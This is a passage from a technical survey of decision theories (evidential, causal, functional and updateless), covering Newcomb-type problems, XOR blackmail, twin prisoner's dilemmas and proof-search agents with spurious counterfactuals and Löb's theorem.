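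The predictor has to predict how the agent would respond to a particular observation. MacDermott and colleagues describe two problems with simply predicting whether the agent will take one box. An agent could make every prediction false by taking one box exactly when the million is missing. The graph would also contain a loop, since the prediction affects what the agent sees, and hence its act, while the act determines the prediction. Predicting the agent's policy instead avoids the loop.

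An agent that never conditions on observations can still respond to them. If Fiona sees rain, she sets the node for her response to rain. That node affects outcomes only where it is raining, so she takes an umbrella.

*Operationalizing FDT* also recommends never updating on observations, for a separate reason. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin toss determines whether experimenters wake Beauty once (heads) or twice (tails), and she cannot remember any earlier waking. On one common view, she should think tails twice as likely as heads whenever she is awake. If she follows EDT, she also attributes the winnings from both wakings after tails to each decision to bet, so she counts the second waking twice and accepts odds of 4 to 1 when 2 to 1 would be fair. FDT has the same problem because it too attributes the results of several acts to one decision.

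Under this remedy, the agent may update on an argument that it works through itself, but not on the display of a calculator that has worked through the same argument. Hebbar calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and doesn't know whether a better remedy exists.

### Updatelessness without logical causality

Decision theorists call a theory "updateless" if it evaluates policies without conditioning on what the agent has observed. MacDermott and colleagues find that updatelessness, not logical causality, explains why FDT takes one box in Transparent Newcomb. The physical and logical graphs are the same, as in the standard Newcomb's problem, so an updateless version of CDT also takes one box. The agent has to evaluate policies and also stop conditioning on the full box, because if it kept that observation, it would normally take both boxes.

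They classify decision theories by whether they are updateless and by whether they condition, intervene in a physical graph or intervene in a logical graph:

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
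| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT differs from FDT only in the last column. Parfit's hitchhiker does not require a logical node either, if the driver judges the agent by examining it, like a predictor who scans the agent's circuitry.

The main argument for being updateless is that agents who update would want to bind themselves in advance. In Transparent Newcomb, a CDT or EDT agent expects to win $11,000, and could raise this to $990,010 by committing in advance to take only one box if the second box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the box. They think it is better for an agent to act as it would have committed to act, without needing the commitment or the blindfold.

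Schwarz considers the resulting advice "insane" in some cases, including Transparent Newcomb. In one of his examples, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and FDT recommends refusing. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer starts a program that will publish damaging information, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day. The blackmailer starts it only if she expects the victim to pay, but she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting this of someone who would refuse. A policy of refusing therefore costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so Fiona, the FDT agent, refuses. She does so even after receiving the blackmail letter, when she can tell that the blackmailer has made this mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

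The averages are a good reason to adopt the policy before any letter arrives, but they do not settle whether someone who has received the letter should still choose by averaging over cases she knows are not her own. A defender of FDT has to argue that she should, and Schwarz's example is meant to make this hard to believe.

Forgetting downstream observations also falls short of full updatelessness. In "logical counterfactual mugging", a predictor asks the agent for money because some distant digit of π is odd. If the digit had been even, she would have given a larger sum to any agent she expected to pay in the odd case. The digit is not downstream of the agent's decision, so the agent remembers it and refuses to pay. *Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges that its version of FDT would pay only with an added rule for ignoring such logical facts.

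### XOR blackmail

The hitchhiker's problem tests whether an agent should forget, but not whether it should cut arrows. Soares and Fallenstein devised a case that separates cutting from conditioning, at least for physical acts. "XOR" is the logical term for "one or the other but not both". A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, who is honest but greedy, finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true:

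- there are no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter
- there are termites, and she will not pay on receiving it

Once the homeowner has received the letter, paying implies that she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing implies that she has termites and loses $1,000,000, so under EDT she pays. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites. Homeowners who would pay simply get the letter only when their houses have none. If 10% of houses have termites, these homeowners lose 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900 on average, and those who would refuse lose $100,000.

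David Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news" in this way. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right, but that Newcomb's problem does not prove it, because FDT and other rivals agree with EDT there. FDT and CDT both disagree with EDT in XOR blackmail.

CDT cuts the arrow from the homeowner's decision procedure to her act. Paying is then no evidence about the procedure, the prediction or the termites, so she keeps her $1,000. If she instead sets the logical node N for her response to the letter, there is no arrow to cut, because N has no parents. When she sets N to "pay" and then conditions on having received the letter, she concludes that there are no termites, so she pays under option 1, as she does under EDT. Under FDT she refuses, because she does not condition on the letter.

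The order of the steps matters too. If the homeowner first uses the letter to update her probability of termites and only then sets N, setting N doesn't change that probability, and she refuses. MacDermott and colleagues expect the updating version of FDT to disagree with EDT about this problem. They are right if the agent updates before it intervenes, but not if it intervenes first.

*Operationalizing FDT* describes a logical variant in which cutting does matter. Early in life, before you have heard of updatelessness, you find a proof that you will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money is not upstream of dying in the logical graph. Under option 4 you burn the money, and under option 2 you do not.

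The post gives no graph for this case, but in the simplest one that fits, burning the money and dying have a common parent, C. C is a logical fact that makes you burn the money and live if it is true, and keep the money and die if it is false. Neither burning nor dying is downstream of the other, so forgetting downstream observations leaves their correlation in place. Conditioning on burning the money then implies C, and therefore survival. Option 2 cuts the arrow from C to your decision, so the chance of dying is the same whatever you do, and you keep the money. If the proven statement counted as downstream of your decision, as the letter does in the ordinary version, you would forget it under option 4 and keep the money there too.

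Hebbar does not choose between the two options. The situation may be impossible, since it is hard to see how an agent that never updates on observations could prove such a statement without a logical connection from burning the money to dying. An agent using option 4 also seems more likely to cooperate with distant agents who reason similarly, because it would treat its own cooperation as evidence of theirs. Someone who finds this attractive has a reason to leave the arrows uncut.

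### Conditioning on an output that does not occur

Options 3 and 4 keep the node's own probabilities, so they work only if every output the agent considers has a positive probability. In Sjölander's models, for example, E(U | A = a) is the average utility of the agents who perform a, which is undefined if nobody does. Replacing the node's equation avoids this problem, even when the node has no parents, because it discards the old probabilities.

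Yudkowsky and Soares let their EDT agent, Eve, ignore acts with probability zero. If Eve is certain that she will take a $1 bill and leave a $100 bill, she therefore takes the $1, which makes her certainty correct. A little doubt may not help. Suppose a cosmic ray very occasionally makes people do the opposite of what they otherwise would, and anyone affected needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If Eve almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has struck her, in which case she ends up $900 worse off, so she takes the $1 again.

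The difficulty is greater for a logical node, because a cosmic ray cannot change what a program returns on a fixed input. Once the agent has worked out its output, it assigns probability zero to every other output.

One suggestion is to add a small random error to every act and let its probability shrink towards zero. The conditional probabilities are then always defined, but they may not be the ones the decision requires. Suppose two identical robots in the prisoner's dilemma know that their program returns "cooperate", and each has its own tiny chance of error. If one defects, it must have made an error, and the other has almost certainly cooperated. Conditional on defecting, a robot expects a payoff of 3, compared with 2 for cooperating. If they instead know that the program returns "defect", cooperating by mistake brings 0 and defecting brings 1. Defecting looks better in both cases,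 so the errors make EDT behave like CDT. To cooperate, the robot would have to condition on a different output of the shared program, and the random errors provide no information about that.

Although Christiano is an evidentialist, he writes in *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018) that an important argument for CDT is that EDT can involve conditioning on the impossible.

### The case for conditioning alone

Evidentialists nevertheless think they can do without the do-operator. One attraction is that probabilistic independence has an exact definition, whereas philosophers often consider causal influence ill-defined, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes. A theory that uses only conditioning would also need no separate account of logical causation.

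Christiano argues in *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist* that the statistical relationships in a causal graph are all that matters for decisions. If an agent conditions on its decision and every input to it, the result is the same as intervening on the decision. Suppose Cheryl's potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas only by giving her a craving that she can feel. Once she takes the craving into account, eating a banana gives her no further evidence of the deficiency, so EDT recommends eating it, as CDT does. Christiano later called this part of the argument "wrong or at least badly incomplete", because people cannot always observe the inputs to their own decisions.

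The same approach applies to logical facts. An agent that knows all the inputs to its decision but has not yet worked out the output can still learn from the output what an identical agent will do. EDT uses that correlation whether or not it is causal.

One reader objected that the chain A → B → C and its reverse fit the same probabilities. Christiano replied that the graph should include the agent's decision. A decision that affects A is correlated with C in the original chain but independent of C in the reversed one. Another reader pointed out that this agreement between conditioning and intervening holds only for acts that have some chance of happening.

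*Dutch-Booking CDT* argues that if agents' causal expectations for an act differ from their conditional expectations, a bookmaker can exploit them by offering bets on which they lose money overall. The paper acknowledges the same limitation, that its argument does not apply to acts with probability zero.

EDT still has to become updateless to pay Parfit's driver. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It gives the same answers as FDT in their three test problems. One can also learn the probabilities it needs by watching how similar agents fare, whereas nobody knows how to discover the effects of a logical intervention. They find that the two theories seem to differ only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. The theories may also differ on the logical version of XOR blackmail, because updateless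 EDT keeps any correlation that comes from a common parent.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, proposes a compromise between CDT and EDT. An agent should evaluate each act by assuming that the act is compatible with all the facts its decision does not causally affect. If the agent assumes that those facts determine its act, it should reason as EDT does, and otherwise as CDT does. A robot that knows its program and input determine its act would therefore condition on its act.

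*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies conditioning to agents that learn. These agents assign probabilities to whole universes, each containing the agent's own policy and its surroundings, so a decision is an event inside the universe rather than an intervention from outside. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent might assign probability one half to both players cooperating and one half to both defecting. If it treated the two policies as independent, each of these outcomes would have probability one quarter. The paper measures the dependence between the policies as the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, here log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. The agent expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates without considering any logical counterfactual.

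The main discussion of these connections assumes that every act has positive probability in every universe, so that the conditional probabilities are well defined. This excludes universes that contain a deterministic robot, because the robot's program gives all but one of its possible acts zero probability. An appendix covers the general case.

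## Ordinary variables in place of the logical node

A robot that knows its program returns "two boxes" cannot condition on "one box", because it gives that output probability zero. But its programmers could have written a different program, and supposing that they did contradicts no mathematics. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore think an agent doesn't need a logical node if it instead supposes that it was a different kind of agent.

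### A different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares build FDT on a mathematical falsehood. An agent could instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A." This is an ordinary contingent claim, since some possible agents do choose A in the same situation. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter.

Schwarz defends causal decision theory against Yudkowsky and Soares, who accuse its proponents of changing the act while holding the output of the agent's decision function fixed. He replies that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine that your decision function recommends one box.

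If both theories can suppose that the agent's function is different, they must disagree about something else. One candidate is the time at which the difference begins. Let K₀ be the agent's disposition when the predictor examines it, and K₁ its disposition when it chooses:

- K₁ := K₀
- Act := K₁
- Prediction := K₀ if the predictor is accurate (probability 0.99), and the other option if she is not

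These are all physical variables. We can set K₀ and K₁ separately, because an agent's disposition might change between the examination and the choice. With p for the probability that the opaque box is full, the expected payoffs are:

| When the difference begins | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the examination: do(K₀) | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| At the moment of choice: do(K₁) | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

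"I am the kind of agent who takes one box" fits both rows, but the first row gives FDT's answer and the second gives CDT's. The change in the second row comes later and leaves more of the past as it was, so anyone who wants the smallest departure from what actually happened will prefer that row. Someone who wants to take one box needs a reason to prefer the first.

### Counterfactual Robustness

The phrase "the agent's decision function" is ambiguous in the same way as "the number of planets". There could have been nine planets instead of eight, but the number eight could not have been nine. Kocurek distinguishes the function the agent actually has, f, from whatever function the agent might have, F. If f recommends two boxes, "f recommends one box" is impossible, but "F recommends one box" is false but possible.

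Kocurek thinks the second reading suits most people, because few of us know which function describes how we decide. An agent's uncertainty about this should affect its expected utilities, and it can only do so if the agent makes suppositions about F. He also thinks this reading is arguably enough for the recommendations that FDT's supporters want. In "Death in Damascus", for example, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo and lose a night's sleep. Death's book already lists where the agent will be. If F recommended staying, the book would list Damascus, and if F recommended fleeing, it would list Aleppo. The agent will meet Death either way, so it should stay and sleep. This reasoning requires F to have been different before Death's book was complete, as in the first row of the table.

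Some agents cannot avoid the impossible supposition by talking about F. Kocurek identifies them with a condition called Counterfactual Robustness. Write P(X ‖ Y) for the probability that X would be true if Y were. The condition is

P(F = f ‖ F recommends a) = P(F = f ‖ f recommends a) = 1.

An agent that meets this condition is certain that it would still have f if its function F, whatever that is, recommended a, and also if f itself recommended a. So if F recommended one box, f would have to recommend one box, which is impossible. Each supposition guarantees the other, so with a few modest further assumptions, each outcome has the same probability under both.

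Kocurek thinks people rarely meet the condition. Someone might meet it after years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or because she is so convinced of a decision theory that she is certain she would follow whatever it recommended. He finds it more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code.

But an agent that has read its code may still fail the condition, because the condition concerns what the agent would be certain of under a supposition, which can differ from what it is certain of now. A woman who knows she is left-handed does not remain certain of it when she supposes she was right-handed. Likewise, a robot that has read its code can conclude that its code would have been different if it had chosen differently. Fiona, the FDT agent, meets the condition because she remains an FDT agent in every world she imagines. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares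 assume this without giving a reason.

### Decisions as causes

Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that the difference should begin before the prediction. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976. He still considers himself a causal decision theorist, but he came to think that an agent who complains that the predictor rewards irrationality cannot be very rational.

He starts with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and the payment depends only on its reading. By noon you will have nothing to gain from drinking, so it seems you cannot form the intention.

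An ordinary decision graph for this puzzle has nodes for drinking, the scanner's reading, the reward and how you feel. Spohn adds a node for the decision itself, by which he means the whole state of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He calls the result a "reflexive" decision graph. If you decide only at noon, the decision node has an arrow to drinking but none to the scanner's reading, and you should refuse to drink. If you decide before midnight and do not reconsider, the decision node has arrows to both. In that case, deciding to drink brings $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, so you should decide to drink, and at noon you carry out the decision.

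His graph of Newcomb's problem also has ordinary causal arrows from the decision to the act and to the prediction. Intervening on the decision gives the payoffs for do(K₀), so the agent takes one box. Ellery Eells had earlier drawn a graph in which an unknown factor causes both the decision and the prediction, with no arrow from the decision to the prediction. In that graph, an agent that knows its own state of mind learns nothing about the prediction from its act, so it should take both boxes. The two graphs differ in whether the predictor responds to the decision or only to something that came before it.

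Spohn also explains how to remove the decision node. Removing it replaces its arrows to the act and the prediction with a single arrow from the act to the prediction, even though the prediction came first. He interprets this arrow as a trace of the omitted common cause, not as backward causation. In the smaller graph, do(Act = one box) changes the prediction, whereas in the full graph it does not. The smaller graph would therefore wrongly imply that the prediction would change if a stray particle made the agent take one box. It is correct only if "setting the act" means setting the decision that leads to it.

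In the usual story, the agent starts thinking about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to one box all along, and may discover this by deliberating. He notes that people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. In Neal's version of the problem, the agent has ample time, and even pencil and paper, to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, so the equation K₁ := K₀ may fail.

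A predictor who is almost always right must foresee where such deliberation will lead. Neal argues that the predictor can do this only by simulating the agent's thoughts. If consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulation is conscious too, and a person facing the boxes cannot tell whether she is the participant or the simulation. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares only about what the participant receives. If she is the simulation, taking one box instead of two physically causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If she is the participant, it costs $1,000. Taking one box gains $499,500 on average, so CDT recommends it without needing a logical node.

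This argument fails for an agent that can tell whether it is in the simulation. As *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) points out, such an agent would do best to take one box inside the simulation and both boxes outside it.

### Policy-dependent source code

*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a post by Jessica Taylor, considers a robot that learns that its source code is "A" and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and confirms that A returns X. What would have happened if it had taken Y? Taylor reasons as follows:

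1. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different. A policy specifies an action for every series of observations the robot might make.
2. The same code cannot produce two policies, so the robot's code would have been different too. Call it "B".
3. The robot would then have seen that its code was B, not A.

According to Taylor, it is therefore a mistake to ask what would have happened if the robot had taken Y after seeing "A", and we do not need a world in which A returns Y. Taylor prefers this account to "counterfactual nonrealism", the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. But the account conflicts with the usual assumption that what an agent observes depends only on its earlier actions, because what the robot sees at the start depends on its whole policy, including what it would do later.

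The supposition also affects the more distant past, since the programmers must have written B. Abram Demski objected in the comments that this only moves the contradiction back to the process that led the programmers to write A. Taylor replied that the differences would eventually trace back to something that could have been otherwise, such as random events, the initial state of the universe or the laws of physics.

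Demski also objects that a world with different code may be too different to be useful. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between left, which always gives a reward of 10, and right, which gives 5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite all this experience, and such programs may exist mainly in strange worlds. If the reward for going right is 100 in a tenth of those worlds and 5 in the rest, the average is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. This is more than the 10 from going left, so the robot goes right and gets 5.

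Taylor agreed that such worlds could be strange enough to cause trouble, but thought a logical counterfactual was even stranger, because we have to suppose that the robot goes right *because* that is the best way to pursue its goal. It is easier to imagine that the robot has another goal or does not maximise anything. Taylor also expected the approach to have much in common with EDT, since both treat an agent's choices as evidence of what sort of agent it is.

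Another reader proposed changing the code as little as possible, so that the alternative program, A′, is identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of policy-dependent source code. It resolves another difficulty Taylor conceded, that many different programs would have taken Y. It also solves the problem of left and right if it replaces the code without changing whatever led to that code, as the do-operator does. Going right then still yields 5, and the robot goes left.

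We must still replace A with A′ somewhere. If the robot and a predictor both loaded their programs from a master file, we could make the replacement in that file, and the predictor would expect the robot to take Y. If we replaced A only in the robot's memory, the predictor would still expect X. The description of A′ fits both edits.

### A decision theory as a physical variable

Sjölander treats the agent's decision theory as a trait that education could change, and includes it in a structural model of Newcomb's problem. The variable G stands for everything else that the predictor uses, such as the agent's age, sex and education. Apart from random influences on the first four variables, the equations are:

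- Decision theory: D := f_D(G)
- The agent's beliefs about the situation: M := f_M(G, D)
- Prediction: Y := f_Y(G, D), which is 1 for "two boxes" and 0 for "one box"
- Act: A := f_A(D, M, G), with the same coding
- Payoff: U := xA + z(1 − Y)

Here x is the small prize and z the large one. There is no arrow from A to Y because the prediction comes first. The arrow from D to Y allows the predictor to respond to signs of the agent's decision theory, such as eye movements, body language or brain activity.

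Sjölander measures a theory by the average payoff if a policymaker could make everyone follow it, which is E(U | do(D = d)). With correct beliefs, everyone who follows CDT takes both boxes. Everyone who follows EDT takes one, provided the predictor is accurate enough. Let q_C and q_E be the probabilities that she predicts "two boxes" when everyone follows CDT and when everyone follows EDT. The average payoffs are:

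- CDT: x + z(1 − q_C)
- EDT: z(1 − q_E)

Subtracting the second from the first gives x − z(q_C − q_E). CDT therefore does better exactly when

q_C − q_E < x/z.

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If switching everyone from EDT to CDT changes more than one prediction in a thousand from "one box" to "two boxes", EDT does better. Three predictors illustrate this:

| What the predictor responds to | q_C | q_E | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
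|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only age, sex and education | 0.5 | 0.5 | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| Mostly these, and slightly to body language | 0.501 | 0.499 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The decision theory itself, with 99% accuracy | 0.99 | 0.01 | $11,000 | $990,000 |

We cannot tell from a predictor's past record which row she belongs in. If people's schooling largely determines which decision theory they follow, the first predictor could have been right 99% of the time. Teaching everyone a new theory would then ruin her accuracy without changing her predictions. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recommends taking both boxes in a similar case, where the predictor looks only for a gene that is 99.9% correlated with taking both.

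Sjölander extends this result to every other theory that recommends the same act to all agents by assuming that theories that recommend the same act also lead to the same predictions. Without that assumption, a theory might do well just because its followers are hard to predict.

Sjölander also considers theories under which agents choose at random. If an agent takes both boxes with probability p, and the predictor expects two boxes with probability q(p), the average payoff is xp + z(1 − q(p)). This can exceed the average payoff under either EDT or CDT. For example, if the predictor always expects the more likely act, agents who take both boxes 49% of the time always find the million and average $1,000,490.

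Every supposition in this model is possible, because D is a fact about a person and could have been different. But the model compares theories someone might teach, not acts an agent might choose. Even with the third predictor, a CDT agent takes both boxes, because it intervenes on A and not on D. An agent could use the averages to choose between the boxes only if it treated its choice as setting D before the prediction, which a causal decision theorist would refuse to do.

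### Swapping in another function

In the theory Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT′, an agent imagines having other functions and imitates the best of them. They object that the counterpossible returns when there is a predictor of the agent's real function, d, because the agent has to suppose that d behaves differently.

Whether she does depends on how she learns about the agent. Let g be a function that returns "one box":

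| How the predictor learns about the agent | What she would find if the agent had g |
|---|---|
| She examines the agent | g |
| She and the agent load their programs from the same file, and the programmers wrote g in it | g |
| She copied the agent's program, and someone replaced the agent's program later | d |
| She wrote her own program, which happens to compute d | d |

The objection fails in the first two cases. The predictor has a different function to predict, so nobody has to suppose that d returned anything unusual. It also doesn't matter that the agent really runs d, because if g is the best candidate, d imitates it and returns "one box". A predictor who works out what d does will therefore fill the box.

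In the third case, the agent can still get a full box by supposing that the replacement happened before the predictor made her copy. That doesn't work in the fourth case, because the predictor would still have d whatever program the agent had, so an FDT′ agent takes both boxes. FDT recommends taking one box, because setting the output of d also changes the predictor's answer. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection therefore succeeds only where the agent and the predictor have the same function for unrelated reasons.

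### Two agents with no shared history

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine two species that independently develop the same theory of rational choice. Suppose people and aliens on opposite sides of the universe each build a robot, and both robots end up with the same program. The robots play the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and each knows that the other has the same program.

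With a logical node for the program's output, the human-built robot compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. Suppose two ordinary variables replace the logical node, C₁ for the program in the human-built robot and C₂ for the program in the alien one. No arrow connects them and they have no common cause, so an intervention on C₁ leaves C₂ unchanged. Both robots then defect, as they do under CDT, and get 1 each.

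Spohn's decision node does not help, since a decision in one robot's memory has no effect on the other robot. Neal's uncertainty about being a simulation does not help either, because a robot that could not tell which of the two it was would still affect only one of the two acts. In Taylor's account, the result depends on how far back the difference goes. Other laws of physics might have given both robots different programs, but a small edit to one robot's code would not change the other's. Sjölander's policymaker could make both robots cooperate if she could set D for both, but she can't, because nobody on Earth can teach the aliens a decision theory.

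Schwarz thinks it is an advantage that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" covers only the agent's own disposition. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having the child. But if the man supposes only that he himself is different, his existence is not at risk, because his disposition could not have affected his father's decision. He can then remain childless and avoid the misery. Anyone who wants the robots to cooperate but the man to remain childless has to explain why the two cases differ.

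One could instead suppose that *both* robots had a different program. This is also contingent, since there are possible worlds where people and aliens both build robots that run g. The robot would then compare 2 with 1 and cooperate. But this supposition combines two separate physical changes, and nothing in the causal graph gives the robot a reason to make the second whenever it makes the first. In FDT, the reason is that both robots compute the same function, but this relies on the logical node again.

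*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to preserve cooperation between copies without using counterpossibles. It treats two functions as equivalent if relabelling their inputs and outputs turns one into the other. The agent looks for equivalences it can exploit, and otherwise follows CDT. It therefore cooperates with a copy of itself, and since equivalence does not depend on history, the alien robot seems to qualify as well.

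An equivalence describes how the two functions actually behave. If the human-built robot behaved differently and the alien one did not, they would no longer be equivalent. To infer that the alien robot would change too, the agent has to hold the equivalence fixed while varying its own output, which is what an arrow from a logical node represents. The post rejects the gene as a reason to take one box because we would need to see the gene change with the agent's decision. Watching both robots' moves change together across many different games would show only how the moves depend on the game. Nobody could see what the alien robot would do if the same program returned something else in the same game.

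Similar conditions may have led both species to the same program, but the conditions on each planet are separate events. Changing them on one planet would not change the other planet's robot, so a single variable for those conditions, with ordinary causal arrows to both programs, would misrepresent them.

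## Proof search in place of intervention

The robots on opposite sides of the universe have no physical variable in common, but anyone who has both programs can prove that their outputs match. This proof does not need an arrow between the outputs, so some researchers propose dropping the graph. For each act, the agent assumes that its algorithm returns that act and looks for a proof of the resulting payoff.

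### Deriving the payoff from the output

Soares and Fallenstein observe that a full description of the environment is itself an algorithm, which contains the agent's algorithm and calculates how well the agent does. Let A() be the output of the agent's algorithm and E() the payoff that the environment calculates. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a formal system for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. The procedure is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009:

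1. List the possible payoffs from best to worst.
2. Take the best payoff o. For each act a in turn, check whether PA proves "A() = a → E() = o", and return the first act for which it does.
3. If there is no such act, repeat step 2 with the next payoff.
4. If every payoff fails, return the first act in alphabetical order.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, E() runs the agent's algorithm once for each player. The agent makes three checks:

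| Payoff | Act | What follows if A() returns this act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cooperate | Both cooperate, and the payoff is 2 | No proof |
| 3 | Defect | Both defect, and the payoff is 1 | No proof |
| 2 | Cooperate | Both cooperate, and the payoff is 2 | Proof found, so cooperate |

The agent never has to locate its twin in the environment. A proof that their outputs match is enough, even if the twin's program is written in another language. This removes one difficulty of drawing logical graphs, at least where PA can prove the match.

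In these formulas, "p → q" is a material conditional, which differs from an arrow in a graph. It is false only when p is true and q is false, so it holds whenever p is false, whatever q is.

### An algorithm that always returns "Low"

Suppose the acts High, Med and Low bring payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and we use the procedure to find the best act for an algorithm that always returns "Low". PA can prove that this algorithm does not return "Med". It can therefore prove "A() = Med → E() = 3", because the "if" part is false. The procedure then recommends Med if it checks Med before High, so it gives the right answer only if it happens to check High first. Soares and Fallenstein note that such "spurious" proofs can arise whenever the algorithm provably does not take an act.

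An intervention would avoid this mistake. In a graph with a node N for the output, do(N = Med) deletes the equation N := Low and gives a payoff of 2. Proof search keeps every fact about the algorithm, including the one that contradicts the supposition.

The procedure is more reliable when it evaluates itself. Suppose PA could prove that the agent will not cooperate with its twin. PA could then also prove that if the agent cooperates, it gets 3. The agent looks for this proof first, so it would cooperate. But PA can also verify the result of this search, so it would prove that the agent cooperates, contradicting the first proof. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that the agent will not cooperate.

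More generally, a proof that the agent will not take some act would yield a proof that the act brings the best payoff. The agent would then either take that act, which contradicts the first proof, or take another act that provably brings the best payoff, which does no harm.

This defence depends on the consistency of PA. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the agent would take whichever act it checked first. Vladimir Slepnev makes a similar argument in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), but assumes the stronger condition that the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

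The defence also relies on what PA cannot prove. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the argument above that the agent cooperates cannot be carried out in PA. Standard set theory can prove that PA is sound, so an observer who uses it can work out that the agent cooperates. If this observer runs the same procedure to find the agent's best act, "if the agent defects, the payoff is 3" has a spurious proof, and the procedure recommends defecting.

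### Taking $5 instead of $10

The order of the search matters because of Löb's theorem, which states that PA proves a statement S whenever it proves "if S is provable, then S is true."

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let S be "both cooperate". If S is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that S is provable, so they do cooperate. The opponents need not be copies of each other. PrudentBot, a more selective program, cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. A graph with a single node for both outputs would not cover such a case.

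The same theorem can lead an agent to choose badly. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers an agent that can take either $5 or $10. Instead of working down from the best payoff, it finds one provable payoff for each act and then compares them. It might reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
2. PA then proves that the agent does not take the $10, and so also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0".
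3. The agent finds this proof, along with a proof that taking the $5 brings $5. It therefore takes the $5.
4. So if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, it does take the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this, and the agent takes the $5.

Step 3 requires PA to prove that the agent will find the spurious proof of $0 before any proof of another payoff. Without this condition, the same argument would show that the agent takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that when agents know their own search order, their choice depends only on the actual payoffs and the first payoff they check for each act. An agent that first checks a payoff of $5 for taking the $5 and $0 for taking the $10 takes the $5, but it takes the $10 if the first payoff it checks for that act is $10.

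A malicious source could also exploit the problem. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and follows it if it is valid. The source can supply a valid proof that a certain act is best, but the conclusion is true only because the agent will act on the proof.

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some act. If so, it takes that act immediately. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, PA can prove from the code for the boxes that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000. Suppose PA also proved that taking one box brings $42. The two payoffs for taking one box contradict each other, so PA would prove that the agent does not take one box. The chicken rule would then make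 the agent take one box, and PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, the agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes one box.

Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent in his class can guarantee the best result only if it begins its search for every act with a payoff at least as high as any that is possible, which has the same effect as the chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure does this by starting from the best payoff. Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could.

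A later post, *a solution to spurious counterfactuals*, reaches the same idea with a technique from proof theory. The technique ensures that any proof that the agent will not take an action is longer than the proof of what that action leads to.

### Oracles, missing proofs and probabilities

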